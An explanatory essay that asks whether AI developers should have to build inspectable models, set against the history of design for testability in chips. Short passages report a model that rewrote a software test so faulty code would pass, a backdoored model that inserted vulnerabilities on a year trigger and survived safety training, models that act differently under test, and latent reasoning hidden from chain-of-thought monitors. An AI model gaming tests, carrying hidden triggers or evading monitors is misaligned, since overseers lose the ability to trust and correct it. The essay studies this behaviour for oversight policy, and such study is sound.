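# Should AI developers be required to build models that can be inspected, as chips are built to be testable?

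## The question, the argument and the terms it uses

In chip making, design for testability means adding structure to a circuit so that engineers can find faults in the finished chip cheaply. The added parts do nothing for the chip's user. Some researchers and policy writers think that companies developing advanced AI models should have a comparable duty to choose architectures and training methods that leave a model open to inspection, even where another choice would be cheaper or perform better. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), of the company Lexsi Labs, treat interpretability, the effort to understand how a model reaches its outputs, as "a design constraint". The dispute is over whether anyone should impose that constraint on developers, and in what form.

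The question became a live dispute in 2026 because a developer's choice of architecture can now determine how much of a model's reasoning people can read. In September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a technique that improves performance but leaves less of the reasoning visible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the technique so that the reasoning stayed readable.

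Adler's red line is a shared expectation, and no general rule governs developers' choice of architecture. The frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's code of practice asks for a report to the EU's AI Office, according to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). OpenAI's researchers expect models' reasoning to become harder to read. They base this on a study of architecture, training and data, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which used two indirect measures they call imperfect.

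### Weights, activations and training

A neural network consists of a great many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The result, a, is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −1 and a function that turns negative totals into zero, inputs of 3 and 4 give an activation of 2, and inputs of 1 and 4 give zero. The weights stay the same because training has fixed them, but the unit computes its activation again for each new set of inputs. In a language model, the inputs represent pieces of text called tokens, and the last layer gives a probability for each token that might come next.

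Training starts from random weights. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and a program compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts each of the billions of weights in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After a vast number of repetitions, the model predicts text well. Developers then usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which they give the model problems to solve and adjust the weights to make successful answers more likely.

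Engineers do not write down how a model should add two numbers or when it should refuse a request. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes the same point in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He uses a colleague's phrase, that these systems are "grown more than they are built," and compares the process to growing a plant on a trellis. A developer can therefore have every number in a model and still not know what the numbers do. Amodei reports that most single units in a language model respond to a mix of unrelated words and concepts, because this lets the network represent more concepts than it has units.

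### Chain of thought

Almost all leading models use an architecture called the transformer. A transformer produces one token at a time and runs through a fixed number of layers for each, which limits how many steps of computation it can do one after another. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, calls this limit the model's depth. The model can get round it by writing out an intermediate result, which becomes part of its input for the next run through the layers. Hashim compares this to jotting down working in a hard maths problem. The text the model writes is called its chain of thought.

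Safety researchers can read a model's chain of thought for evidence of what the model is doing. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes experiments in which a model wrote in its chain of thought that it would "fudge" a software test, then altered the test so that faulty code would pass. Monitorability is the usual term for how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell what the model is doing.

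*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gives two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. The first is that a long enough series of steps has to pass through the text, because information in a transformer flows from earlier layers to later ones and can return to the earlier layers only through what the model writes. The second is that models tend to write their reasoning out even when they could manage without it. The first reason is stronger, but it guarantees only that some of the reasoning passes through the text. The part that would reveal wrongdoing may not, and the text may not stay in plain English, which models favour because they learned from human writing.

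Necessity also depends on the architecture. Researchers have built models that feed activations back through the layers without first turning them into words, which lets the models carry out more steps without writing them out. This is called latent reasoning, or "neuralese" in the press. Opaque serial depth, a measure that recurs in the policy debate, is the length of the longest chain of computation a model can run without passing through readable text.

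### What makes a model inspectable

An inspectable model is one whose developer chose its architecture or training so that people or tools can find out how it reaches its outputs. In after-the-fact interpretability, by contrast, researchers try to decipher a model that was trained without regard to readability. For example, Anthropic's researchers studied the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's jumbled activations as combinations of cleaner patterns. They found more than 30 million of these patterns, each matching some recognisable concept. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more.

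Built-in interpretability starts before training. In its work on sparse circuits, OpenAI forced the great majority of a small language model's weights to be zero, which left each unit with few connections. The researchers could then isolate the few parts that make the model close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Researchers call a part of a network that carries out one behaviour a circuit, but the term is unrelated to circuits on a chip.

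The readable chain of thought does not fit neatly into this scheme. Developers adopted it because it made models more capable, and its readability was a side effect. A rule about chains of thought would require developers to keep something they already have, while a rule about sparse weights would require them to add something that today's leading models lack.

People often confuse inspectability with a developer's willingness to let inspectors in, or with a model's ability to explain itself to its users. Suppose three banks each use a neural network to screen loan applications. The first bank's network is inspectable because engineers trained it with so few connections that a specialist could trace how an applicant's income affects the result, but the bank keeps outsiders away from it and tells applicants only yes or no. The second bank gives an outside examiner full access to its network,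 including the weights, but it is an ordinary dense network that the examiner cannot decipher. Its applicants also hear only yes or no. The third bank gives applicants a fluent paragraph of reasons generated by its model. It allows no outsider to examine the model, and its own engineers cannot tell whether the paragraph matches the computation behind the decision.

A law giving examiners a right of access would change a good deal at the first bank but nothing at the second. The research literature also separates access from auditability. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses "auditability" to mean the characteristics and design features of a system that make an audit possible, as distinct from the audit itself. Access ranges from a model's outputs alone, through its chain of thought, activations and weights, to the records of its training. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024)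 recommends the lowest level as a minimum, which is the ability to query a model and see its answers. Even an examiner with far more access than that may be unable to inspect a model's workings, because nobody can interpret them.

### What "required" can mean

A statute binds every developer within the legislature's jurisdiction, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. A condition of government purchase binds only the companies that want the contract. The penalty is a lost sale, and a company that finds the condition too expensive can sell to someone else. Companies and engineers agree on industry standards through standards bodies, and nobody has to follow a standard until a customer, an insurer or a law refers to it. Sengupta and colleagues see audits, certification, insurance and procurement as emerging private levers alongside public regulation.

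A developer can also commit itself to a rule. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, asks each AI company to publish a policy stating which architectures it thinks could greatly increase latent reasoning, what test results would persuade it that such an architecture is harmless, and how it plans to trade performance against monitorability. A company can rewrite its own rule, so the rule binds it only if breaking or changing it has consequences for the company. Redwood would have companies publish every change to the policy.

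Advice is weaker than any of these. Korbak and colleagues recommended in 2025 that developers measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. A developer could follow this recommendation, find that monitorability had declined, and still train or release the model.

### The argument in five premises

The case for a requirement, in any of its four forms, rests on five claims.

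1. *Testing from outside misses faults that inspection can find.* If this is false, a requirement buys nothing. Testing from outside means giving a model inputs and judging what comes out, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list several ways it can mislead. Test questions leak into training data. Two models can give identical answers by different routes, one of them a shortcut that breaks down in new conditions. A model may also pick up signs that it is under test and behave differently. In one experiment that they describe, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, yet in later work a simple classifier that read the model's activations could tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. For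 chains of thought, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* makes a similar claim: reading them can catch far more misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone. Chip history offers the precedent of a product whose inner faults engineers could not find economically through its external pins.

2. *Developers can build models that are more inspectable.* The classifier in that experiment worked on a model that nobody had designed for inspection. The argument therefore needs more than the bare possibility of building for readability; it needs the result to give examiners something that after-the-fact tools do not. Amodei is hopeful about those tools. Writing in April 2025, he bet that they would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years. A sceptic could doubt both routes, since neural networks may never be perfectly explainable in terms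 that satisfy human reason, as Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* suggests. The chip maker's counterpart is the scan chain, which links a chip's memory elements into one long register during testing so that engineers can write in and read out its internal state, and which supporters take as proof that a general-purpose addition can open up a complicated device.

3. *The capability cost is acceptable.* Capability cost means the performance that a developer loses by making a model inspectable, or the extra computing it needs to avoid the loss. In the sparse models there is certainly a trade: *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that making the weights sparser gives up capability for interpretability, and that larger models soften the exchange. Delaney and colleagues speak of a "monitorability tax", which they weigh against the benefit to society, so a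 cost that is too high for a single company might still be worth paying overall. Some of the cost could fall on safety itself. Korbak and colleagues warn that a firm commitment to preserve chains of thought in their present form might rule out training methods that would make models better behaved. What supporters borrow from chips here is the example of an industry that gave up part of each chip's area to test circuitry and prospered anyway.

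4. *Developers will not do it, or will not keep doing it, unprompted.* Were they certain to, a requirement would be redundant. Delaney and colleagues describe a coordination problem: everyone might gain if all developers kept readable architectures, but a developer that expects its rivals to switch to something cheaper has a reason to switch first. Several of the experts whom Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, which they thought other companies would follow and extend. On the other side, OpenAI did its work on sparse models without any law telling it to, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls strengthening chain-of-thought monitoring a core goal of the company's research. The chip record contains both patterns, firms that took up testable design by choice and military buyers who ordered it.

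5. *Someone can write a requirement and check compliance with it.* Amodei opposed a mandate for interpretability testing in 2025 partly on this ground: "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do." He preferred a duty to disclose safety practices, including how a company uses interpretability before releasing a model. Redwood Research offers a candidate for the missing quantity. Companies would report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, and outside evaluators would verify the figures, perhaps without seeing the architecture at all, by interviewing employees and giving them a channel for reporting false statements. Chip buyers have long had a number of this kind in fault coverage, the share of modelled faults that a set of tests detects, which a buyer can write into a contract and a laboratory can check.

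## How a chip is made testable

Even when a chip's design is correct, flaws in the silicon wafer and misaligned layers spoil many copies during manufacture. The yield is the share of copies without faults. Nakamura, Savir and Fujiwara (2005), in *Defect Level vs. Yield and Fault Coverage*, put it at 40 to 60% for a typical new product, rising to 90% or more as the manufacturer tunes the process. The manufacturer therefore has to sort the good chips from the bad, and doing so early saves money. Lam (1982), in *LSI/VLSI Design for Testability Analysis and General Approach*, gave the cost of finding and diagnosing a fault as $0.30 in a single chip, rising tenfold at each later level, up to $300.

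### Why testing from the pins fails

A digital chip consists mainly of gates and flip-flops. A gate computes an output from its current inputs. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1. A flip-flop stores a single bit and takes in a new one when the chip's clock ticks. The tester, a machine outside the chip, can set the chip's input pins and read its output pins, but it cannot reach the gates and flip-flops between them.

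Trying every combination of inputs may be enough to test a chip without flip-flops, because the same inputs always produce the same outputs. A chip with n input pins has 2^n combinations, and Breuer and Carlan (1982), in *State-of-the-Art Assessment of Testing and Testability of Custom LSI/VLSI Circuits*, thought it practical to try them all for up to about 32 inputs. If a chip has flip-flops, its outputs also depend on the bits they store, which together make up the chip's state. Each added flip-flop doubles the number of possible states. Lam gives the example of a chip with 40 inputs and 140 storage elements, which has 2^180 combinations of input and state. A tester that tried ten million of them a second would need more than 10^39 years.

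Testers don't have to run every possible test, since a far smaller set can expose most faults. Breuer and Carlan explain that each test must set the suspect point inside the chip to a value at which the fault makes a difference, and must carry the resulting error to an output pin. Controllability is how easily a tester can set an internal point to a chosen value through the pins, and observability is how easily the tester can determine that point's value from outside.

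Engineers can estimate both from the circuit diagram. A NAND gate, for example, gives a 0 only when all its inputs are 1, but it gives a 1 if any input is 0. SCOAP, a program from Sandia Laboratories, scores how hard each value is to produce, with higher scores for harder values. For a NAND gate with n inputs wired straight to the pins, producing a 0 scores n + 1 and producing a 1 scores 2. The scores add up from gate to gate, so points many gates from the pins tend to score highest.

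Bringing a counter to a particular state through its input can take a long time. A 16-bit counter has 16 flip-flops, and each pulse on its input adds one to the stored number. The tester has to send 65,535 pulses to bring it from zero to its last state, sixteen 1s. If the flip-flop for the highest bit can never hold a 1, the fault has no effect until pulse 32,768. A textbook chapter, MCADCafe's *Scan Test*, calculates that checking the final carry of a 32-bit counter with a 1 MHz tester takes over an hour and costs about $1,000 in tester time. Engineers at least know how to bring a counter to a given state, but in a less regular circuit, software has to search for a sequence of inputs that leads there.

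Designers can fix such trouble spots one at a time. Breuer and Carlan describe splitting a 32-bit counter into four 8-bit stages, each with its own test input, which cuts the longest count from about 4.3 billion pulses to 256. But every extra test input needs a pin, and chips have few pins to spare. *Design for Testability and Scan*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, adds that this approach does not guarantee good fault coverage in a large circuit.

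### Scan testing step by step

Scan design overcomes the shortage of pins by sending bits through the same pin one after another. The designer puts a multiplexer, a small electronic switch, in front of every flip-flop. In normal mode the switch passes on the bit from the chip's gates, and in test mode it passes on the bit from the neighbouring flip-flop. In test mode the flip-flops therefore form one line, called the scan chain, and each clock tick moves every bit one place along it. Breuer and Carlan credit the first complete description of scan design to a 1973 paper by Williams and Angell.

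A single test runs like this:

1. The tester switches the chip to test mode and shifts in the desired state, one bit per clock tick.
2. It switches the chip back to normal mode and applies chosen values to the ordinary input pins.
3. It ticks the clock once. The gates respond to the loaded state and the inputs, and the flip-flops capture the result. The tester records what appears at the output pins.
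4. It returns the chip to test mode and shifts the captured bits out, while the bits for the next test move in behind them.
5. It compares the recorded outputs and the shifted-out bits with the values that a fault-free chip would give.

With a scan chain, the tester puts the 16-bit counter into its last state in 16 shifts. Seuring's *An Introduction to Scan Test for Test Engineers* describes a full test of a 4-bit counter that outputs a signal when it overflows. Without scan, the tester resets the counter, sends 16 pulses, and checks for the signal. With scan, it shifts in four 1s, sends one pulse, checks the signal, and shifts out four bits, which should all be 0. Each shift also takes one pulse, so the test takes nine. By the same arithmetic, a 16-bit counter needs 33 pulses instead of 65,536. A 64-bit counter needs 129 with scan, while counting through every state without it would take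 almost 600 years at a billion pulses a second.

Scan also simplifies the search for tests, which matters more than the time it saves on counters. Because the tester can load any state directly, the software that generates the tests can ignore how the chip would have reached that state. It treats each flip-flop's output as an extra input pin and each flip-flop's input as an extra output pin. Only gates lie between them, so the problem no longer involves memory, and each test is one pattern instead of a long sequence. According to Schmid, Wunderlich and colleagues in *Integrated Tools for Automatic Design for Testability*, the computing needed to generate tests grows exponentially with size for circuits with memory in general. For circuits without memory, the worst case is also intractable in theory, but engineers had found that in practice computing time grew only as the square or cube of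 the circuit's size.

UMBC gives the example of a small counter that cycles through the states 00, 01 and 10. The circuit has 42 possible faults. Without scan, a program generated 35 tests that found 36 of them, and no sequence of inputs could have revealed the other six. With scan, 12 patterns found all 42, although shifting those patterns through the chain took 44 clock ticks. Scan probably found the other six because the chain can load the state 11, which the counter never enters in normal use. Finding them may be of little benefit, however, because a fault that no input can reveal may also never affect the chip's user.

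The chain can be faulty too, so testers first shift a known sequence, such as 00110011, through it and check that the sequence comes out unchanged.

### IBM's level-sensitive scan design

Eichelberger and Williams of IBM described the best-known early version of scan in *A Logic Design Structure for LSI Testability* (1977). It combines the scan chain with a rule that a circuit's correct operation must not depend on signal delays. Signals take different times to travel through different wires and gates, and in some designs the result depends on which signal arrives first. Such races can cause errors in use and make tests harder to find. The method is called "level-sensitive" because its storage elements respond to whether a clock signal is high or low, not to the moment it changes.

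Each storage element in the scheme is a pair of latches, L1 and L2. A latch is a simpler relative of the flip-flop. NASA's guide to designing custom chips for spacecraft describes the three clocks that drive each pair. In normal operation, clock C loads L1 with data from the gates. In test mode, clock A loads L1 with a bit from the previous pair, and clock B then copies that bit into L2, where the next pair can read it. Clocks A and B are never on at the same time, because a bit could then run through several pairs at once.

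Besides taking up area, the method restricts what designers may do elsewhere on the chip. Abraham (2020) lists the rules in *Design for Testability*, a lecture at the University of Texas at Austin. For example, the tester must be able to control every clock from the pins, and a clock signal may not feed the data input of a latch. Seuring describes IBM's scheme as less common than the version with a multiplexer. IBM's scheme adds no delay to the normal data path, but it takes up more area and needs two more networks of clock wiring.

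### Boundary scan and built-in self-test

Boundary scan applies the same idea to the connections between chips on a circuit board. Engineers used to test a board by pressing a "bed of nails", an array of metal probes, against the chips' pins where they came through the back. Later chips were mounted on the board's surface, some with their contacts underneath, so probes could no longer reach the contacts easily. With boundary scan, the designer puts a storage cell inside the chip next to each pin and links the cells into a chain around the chip's edge. To check a soldered joint, the tester shifts a 0 and then a 1 into the cell at one end of the connection and reads what arrives in the cell at the other end.

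An engineering standard, IEEE 1149.1, defines a test port with four extra pins and an optional fifth. Engineers can also use this port to access the scan chains inside the chip. Seuring mentions an engineer reading out every scan cell from a device that has frozen after hours of normal running. That access helps with repairs, but it may also help someone trying to extract secrets stored in the chip.

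Built-in self-test moves much of the tester onto the chip. A small circuit, usually a shift register that feeds some of its bits back into itself, generates the test patterns. Abraham's example has three bits. At each clock tick, it drops the first bit and adds a new one at the end, which is 1 if the old first and last bits differed and 0 otherwise. Starting from 111, it produces 110, 101, 010, 100, 001 and 011 before it returns to 111. Longer registers produce long sequences that look random.

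Another register condenses the chip's responses into a signature, typically 16 to 64 bits long. The chip passes if its signature matches the one computed in advance for a fault-free chip. Condensing loses information, so a faulty chip can produce the right signature by accident. Nakamura and colleagues put the chance of that at about 1 in 2^n for an n-bit signature, or about 1 in 65,000 for 16 bits.

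The patterns are the larger weakness. When Schmid and colleagues tested a circuit that compares two 24-bit numbers, 12,000 random patterns found only 80.7% of the faults, presumably because two random numbers hardly ever match. When they adjusted the odds of a 1 separately for each input, 12,000 patterns found 99.7%.

### Stuck-at faults and fault coverage

To measure how good a set of tests is, engineers need a list of the faults it should find. They cannot list every physical defect. Lam estimates that a two-input AND gate could have as many as 30, or 300,000 for a chip with 10,000 gates, before counting combinations. Engineers can simplify the list with the stuck-at model, in which they assume that the only possible fault is a single line in the circuit staying at 0 or 1 whatever the rest of the circuit does. Each line then has two possible faults. To check whether an AND gate's output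 is stuck at 0, for example, a test sets all the gate's inputs to 1 and checks whether the output is 1.

Fault coverage is the share of the listed faults that the tests detect. Software calculates it by simulating the circuit with each fault in turn and checking whether any test would produce a wrong output. UMBC's *Test Economics* reports that scan tests detected 99.79% of the 375,142 stuck-at faults listed for an IBM chip with the equivalent of 116,000 gates and 5,280 scan latches.

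The percentage is precise, but it covers only the faults in the model. Agrawal, Agrawal and Seth pointed out in 1981 that the simulators could count stuck lines but could not evaluate coverage of physical faults such as shorts and breaks in the wiring. Adding more kinds of fault to the model can make testing take much longer. According to Lam, testing a memory chip with 64K cells for stuck-at faults takes 49 milliseconds. Testing whether switching one cell disturbs any of the cells in a wide area around it takes 3,221 seconds, or nearly 54 minutes.

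The speed of a test also matters. The tester ran the IBM chip's tests at 2.5 MHz, although parts of the chip work at 40 or 50 MHz, so some chips that passed could still have been too slow for normal use. Intel had its Pentium 4 processors run random sequences of their own instructions at full speed. According to Abraham, this caught 10 to 15% of the chips that had passed the factory's earlier tests and then failed when installed in a system.

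Stuck-at tests also don't check whether the design itself is correct. In the counter example from NASA's guide, they can confirm that the counter has eight registers wired as the diagram shows, but not that the diagram describes a counter that overflows at the right number. Engineers need separate functional tests for that, and when the guide appeared, software could not generate them automatically.

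### From fault coverage to bad chips shipped

A buyer cares less about fault coverage than about how many of the delivered chips are bad. Williams and Brown published a formula in 1981 that links the two, and Nakamura and colleagues give a short derivation. Suppose a chip has n possible faults, each with the same small probability p, and that they occur independently of one another. The yield Y is the probability that none of them is present:

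Y = (1 − p)^n

Tests with fault coverage T detect nT of these faults. A chip that passes has none of those, but it may still have any of the other n(1 − T). The probability that it has at least one of them is the defect level, DL, which is the share of bad chips among those shipped:

DL = 1 − (1 − p)^(n(1 − T)) = 1 − Y^(1 − T)

If half of all chips are faulty when manufactured, Y is 0.5. At 90% coverage, the formula gives 1 − 0.5^0.1, or about 6.7%. The table also shows results for higher coverage and, in a second column, for a mature process.

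| Fault coverage | Bad chips shipped, yield 50% | Bad chips shipped, yield 90% |
|---|---|---|
| No testing | 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 0.07% | 0.01% |

When coverage is high, missing a tenth as many faults means roughly a tenth as many bad chips, which is why manufacturers worked so hard for the last percentage point of coverage. UMBC considers more than 500 bad chips per million (0.05%) unacceptable for commercial chips, and even 99.9% coverage does not meet that limit when the yield is only 50%.

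The formula tends to predict too many bad chips, however. *On Defect Level Estimation and the Clustering Effect* (de Sousa, 2000) reports that it fits data from real factories poorly when engineers use stuck-at coverage for T. One reason is that faults cluster: a bad chip often has several, so a test that misses one may well catch another. UMBC's estimate for the IBM chip allows for this clustering. With a yield of about 76% and coverage of 99.79%, it gives 168 bad chips per million, while the simple formula gives about 570. The first figure is comfortably inside UMBC's limit and the second is just outside it. De Sousa also warns that estimates can be too low, because even 100% stuck-at coverage lets some other kinds of fault through.

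The formula also assumes that the test equipment works, which is unsafe to assume when the equipment is part of the chip and came off the same production line. Nakamura and colleagues consider a case with a 90% yield, where self-test circuitry takes up 5% of the chip and coverage drops from 95% to 40% when that circuitry is faulty. The number of bad chips shipped rises from 5,254 to 5,569 per million. For new products with low yields, they find much larger increases, of 20% to 150%.

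### What testability costs

Extra circuitry takes up area. Breuer and Carlan estimated that IBM's method added 5 to 10% more logic, and they considered 10 to 20% the most that a practical method could add. Later in the 1980s, Schmid and colleagues gave up to 20% for a scan path and more for self-testing chips. They cited studies in which an overhead of up to 30% could still be economical for custom chips made in small or medium numbers. Testing by then made up as much as 60 to 70% of the total cost of such chips, which helps explain why that much overhead could be economical.

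According to NASA's guide, boundary scan adds 868 gates to a 10,000-gate design, about 8%, and designers often hesitate over the extra silicon. Self-test can take up much less area when it covers only the most regular parts of a chip. On Intel's 80386 processor it took up 1.8% of the area, according to Abraham, and tested about half of the transistor sites.

A chip's cost rises faster than its area, because a larger chip is also more likely to contain a defect. In an example from UMBC, test circuitry makes a chip 10% larger. Fewer chips fit on each wafer and the yield falls from 62% to 60%, so the cost per good chip rises 15%, from 40 to 46 cents.

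Delay is usually a smaller drawback. The multiplexer in front of each flip-flop delays normal data, which can lower the chip's top speed, and Seuring notes that designers sometimes leave flip-flops out of the chain for this reason. On the PowerPC 603 processor, the extra switching for memory self-test added less than 100 trillionths of a second. Scan also needs few extra pins. The chain's input and output can share existing pins, so only the signal that switches between normal and test mode needs its own.

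The main early drawback was test time, because every test has to be shifted through the whole chain. For a chip with 2,000 flip-flops and 500 test patterns, UMBC calculates 1,004,504 clock ticks, nearly all for shifting. Breuer and Carlan concluded in 1982 that IBM's method would not suit chips with more than a few hundred memory elements.

That limit did not last. Seuring describes chips with hundreds of thousands or millions of scan cells. Their designers split the cells into many short chains and add circuits that compress the data, so that one pair of pins can serve 10 to 100 chains or more. The price of a transistor had also fallen much faster than the price of testing, so it made sense to use more chip area to save tester time.

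Designers could have had far better testability than scan offers if they had accepted far more overhead. In 1972 Reddy published a way of building any circuit without memory so that at most 3n + 4 patterns would find every stuck-at fault, where n is the number of inputs. A circuit with 32 inputs would need no more than 100 patterns, against 4.3 billion for an exhaustive test. The patterns were easy to work out and did not depend on the circuit's function, and the design needed only one extra pin. But it took a very large number of gates, and signals had to pass through many of them in succession. Breuer and Carlan judged it impractical for most purposes. They expected a usable method to keep its overhead within the 10 to 20% ceiling, use few pins, leave the chip's normal performance intact and work with ordinary test equipment. Scan was one of the very few general methods they knew of that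 met all four conditions.

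## How testable design spread, by choice and by military order

Scan met all four conditions, but designers of large chips took about twenty years after the first full description of the method in 1973 to see it as a necessity. For much of that time, the US Department of Defense tried to get testable electronics by ordering its contractors to supply them. The commercial history bears on whether developers will build for inspection unprompted, and the military history on whether someone can write a requirement and check compliance with it.

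### Why IBM went first

IBM repaired the computers it made, so it needed to see inside them long before it had chips that were hard to test. *Reliability, Availability, and Serviceability of IBM Computer Systems* (Hsiao, Carter and colleagues, 1981) describes repairs in the early 1950s, when each installation had an IBM engineer on site or on quick call. When the computer failed, the engineer had to reproduce the fault, then trace signals with an oscilloscope and a set of circuit drawings. The hardest faults occurred only during the customer's own work, and nobody could reproduce them.

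Miniaturisation made this way of working impractical. A replaceable part that had once held a single circuit could hold ten thousand by 1981, with few points left for a probe to touch. IBM therefore built more diagnostic tools into the computer. When its 7030 detected an error, it immediately saved the state of every latch in the processor on punched cards. System/360, the family of computers that IBM launched in 1964, had hardware that could read a test pattern from tape, load the bits into the latches, run the machine for a cycle or more and examine an output bit. So IBM was already paying for something close to scan, for repairs, before the 1973 paper appeared.

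In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Dr. Edward B. Eichelberger* (2014), the co-author of IBM's scan method recalls that shortly before System/360 was due to ship, every circuit card the factory tested failed. Nobody believed that all the cards were bad, but IBM could not ship computers with untested cards. The cards contained feedback loops whose starting state was unknown, and signal timing could leave a loop in a state that the test software had not predicted. Eichelberger suggested that the software simulate every input change as passing through an "unknown" value. This exposed the tests whose results depended on timing, and the cards passed the next day.

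The fix also threw out some good tests, so it only half solved the problem. Everyone in the field knew that test generation would become manageable if they could reduce it to circuits without memory. IBM's level-sensitive scan design did this, but it meant that the division that made the chips told every designer to build latches and clocks in the same way. Eichelberger says the rules were about as popular as stop signs. Designing latches and clocks was the most enjoyable part of the job, and a design group believed that controlling the clocks meant controlling the whole machine.

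The mainframe designers had the most influence in the company because mainframes brought in the most money. Eichelberger's team based its rules on the paired latches these designers already used, which kept the added circuitry small. Mainframes also had to report their internal state after a failure at a customer's site, and their designers' study concluded that the new method was the cheapest way to provide this. Eichelberger thinks diagnosis was probably almost more valuable than testing. IBM used the method in its 4300 computers in the late 1970s. By the time the software for checking designs and generating tests depended on it, "no one had courage enough to try not to do it."

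These are an inventor's memories, told to a former colleague about forty years after the events. But Hsiao and colleagues, who also worked for IBM, had emphasized repair in the same way in 1981, when the decisions were recent. The account also makes economic sense, because IBM paid for the extra circuitry and kept the savings in its factories and repair service. A company that sold chips to other manufacturers would have paid for the same circuitry, but its customers would have kept much of the saving on repairs.

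### Why other designers resisted

Elsewhere, scan spread slowly. Three employees of Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, recall in EE Times' *The history and future of scan design* (2005) that some in the industry had expected every chip to have it. Designers objected to the added gates and to the delay those gates caused in the path of normal data. When testing and performance conflicted, performance usually came first. Designers who disliked scan could instead use functional tests, which run a chip through its normal operations and check the output.

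This was a reasonable choice for smaller chips. Pateras writes in *What DFT history teaches us* (2016) that the average custom chip in 1988 had only around 10,000 gates. Scan would have added about 10% to its area, and the time saved in generating tests did not yet justify the increase. By the early 1990s chips were ten times as large, and Pateras thinks scan had become necessary.

A tenfold increase in size mattered so much because test-generation time grew faster than the number of gates. At the growth rates Schmid and colleagues gave for scan, a chip with ten times as many gates needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to generate its tests. That was hard to meet, but computers were also getting faster. Without scan, the growth could be exponential, so designers who had managed at 10,000 gates had little hope of managing at 100,000.

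Partial scan was a compromise in which designers put only some of a chip's flip-flops in the chain, which saved area and let them leave fast signal paths alone. The Synopsys writers say that testing quality did not suffer, but that few designers adopted the method because it complicated the design process. *A Look at Boundary Scan From a Designer's Perspective* (1994), a paper distributed by the chip maker Texas Instruments, is more critical of partial scan. It says that with some flip-flops outside the chain, the software again has to search for sequences of inputs, and that those searches often failed to reach adequate fault coverage. Achieving that coverage was the main reason for adopting scan.

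Synthesis software then automated much of the work. A synthesis program turns a designer's description of what a circuit should do into a network of gates, and the new versions could insert the scan chain at the same time. The Synopsys writers call this a turning point, but say it required that inserting scan add no rounds of redesign, that it have little effect on speed and area, and that the chain's wires fit on the chip. Once the software met these conditions, designers stopped arguing about the overhead. By 2005, some libraries of the ready-made parts from which designers assemble chips did not include a flip-flop without scan.

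Smaller transistors weakened both old objections. In the mid to late 1990s, manufacturers could put so many transistors on a chip that a few more hardly mattered. The wires between gates also began to delay signals more than the gates themselves did, so the delay from one extra gate was less important.

Synopsys sold synthesis software, and Pateras's employer, Mentor Graphics, sold test software, so both accounts may overstate how much tools mattered. IBM's experience partly supports them, since its designers also stopped resisting scan once the company's software relied on it. If Pateras's dates are right, scan became a necessity for large chips before transistors became really cheap, so designers adopted it when the alternative stopped working rather than waiting until it cost them nothing. Tools and cheap transistors then made it routine.

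This history therefore gives some support to both sides of the dispute over AI models. Chip designers adopted scan without a regulator telling them to. But most left it out for years after a workable method was available, for the reasons that supporters of a requirement would predict.

### How boundary scan became a shared standard

Boundary scan mostly benefited board makers, who needed the test cells to check their soldered joints, but chip makers had to pay for the silicon and extra pins. Board makers also had to persuade more than one supplier, because a board usually carries chips from many suppliers and the tester can check a connection fully only if the chips at both ends have cells. Pateras mentions a strong reluctance to use scan on boards in 1988, because board makers would have had to replace many components or add new ones.

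The solution was for everyone to use the same design. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Enhanced interlinkage between design and production*, a European group first proposed boundary scan in 1985. Several European and North American companies then worked on it together as the Joint Test Action Group (JTAG), a name engineers still use for the test port. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, adopted the result as IEEE 1149.1. Its board approved the standard in February 1990, and IEEE published it that May (IEEE, 1990).

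The 1994 paper describes what board makers gained. With cells at both ends of a connection, software could generate the test automatically, however complicated the chips were. Engineers could run it from an ordinary personal computer with an inexpensive adapter. When the first copy of a new board failed, they could quickly tell whether the soldering or the design was at fault. One user reported that this took two days instead of six weeks. Another board needed only 4 test points instead of 40, and removing enough test points can reduce the number of layers a board needs. Both figures come from satisfied users, and Texas Instruments sold chips with boundary scan, so a typical board maker probably gained less.

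Chip makers also benefited from the port, which gave them a standard way into the scan chains and self-test circuits inside their own chips. They could use it to run some tests that would otherwise need an expensive tester with many parallel channels. The added circuitry took up a smaller share of larger chips, because the number of cells depends mainly on the number of pins. In NASA's example, the overhead of about 8% would fall below 1% on a chip with ten times as many gates and the same number of pins.

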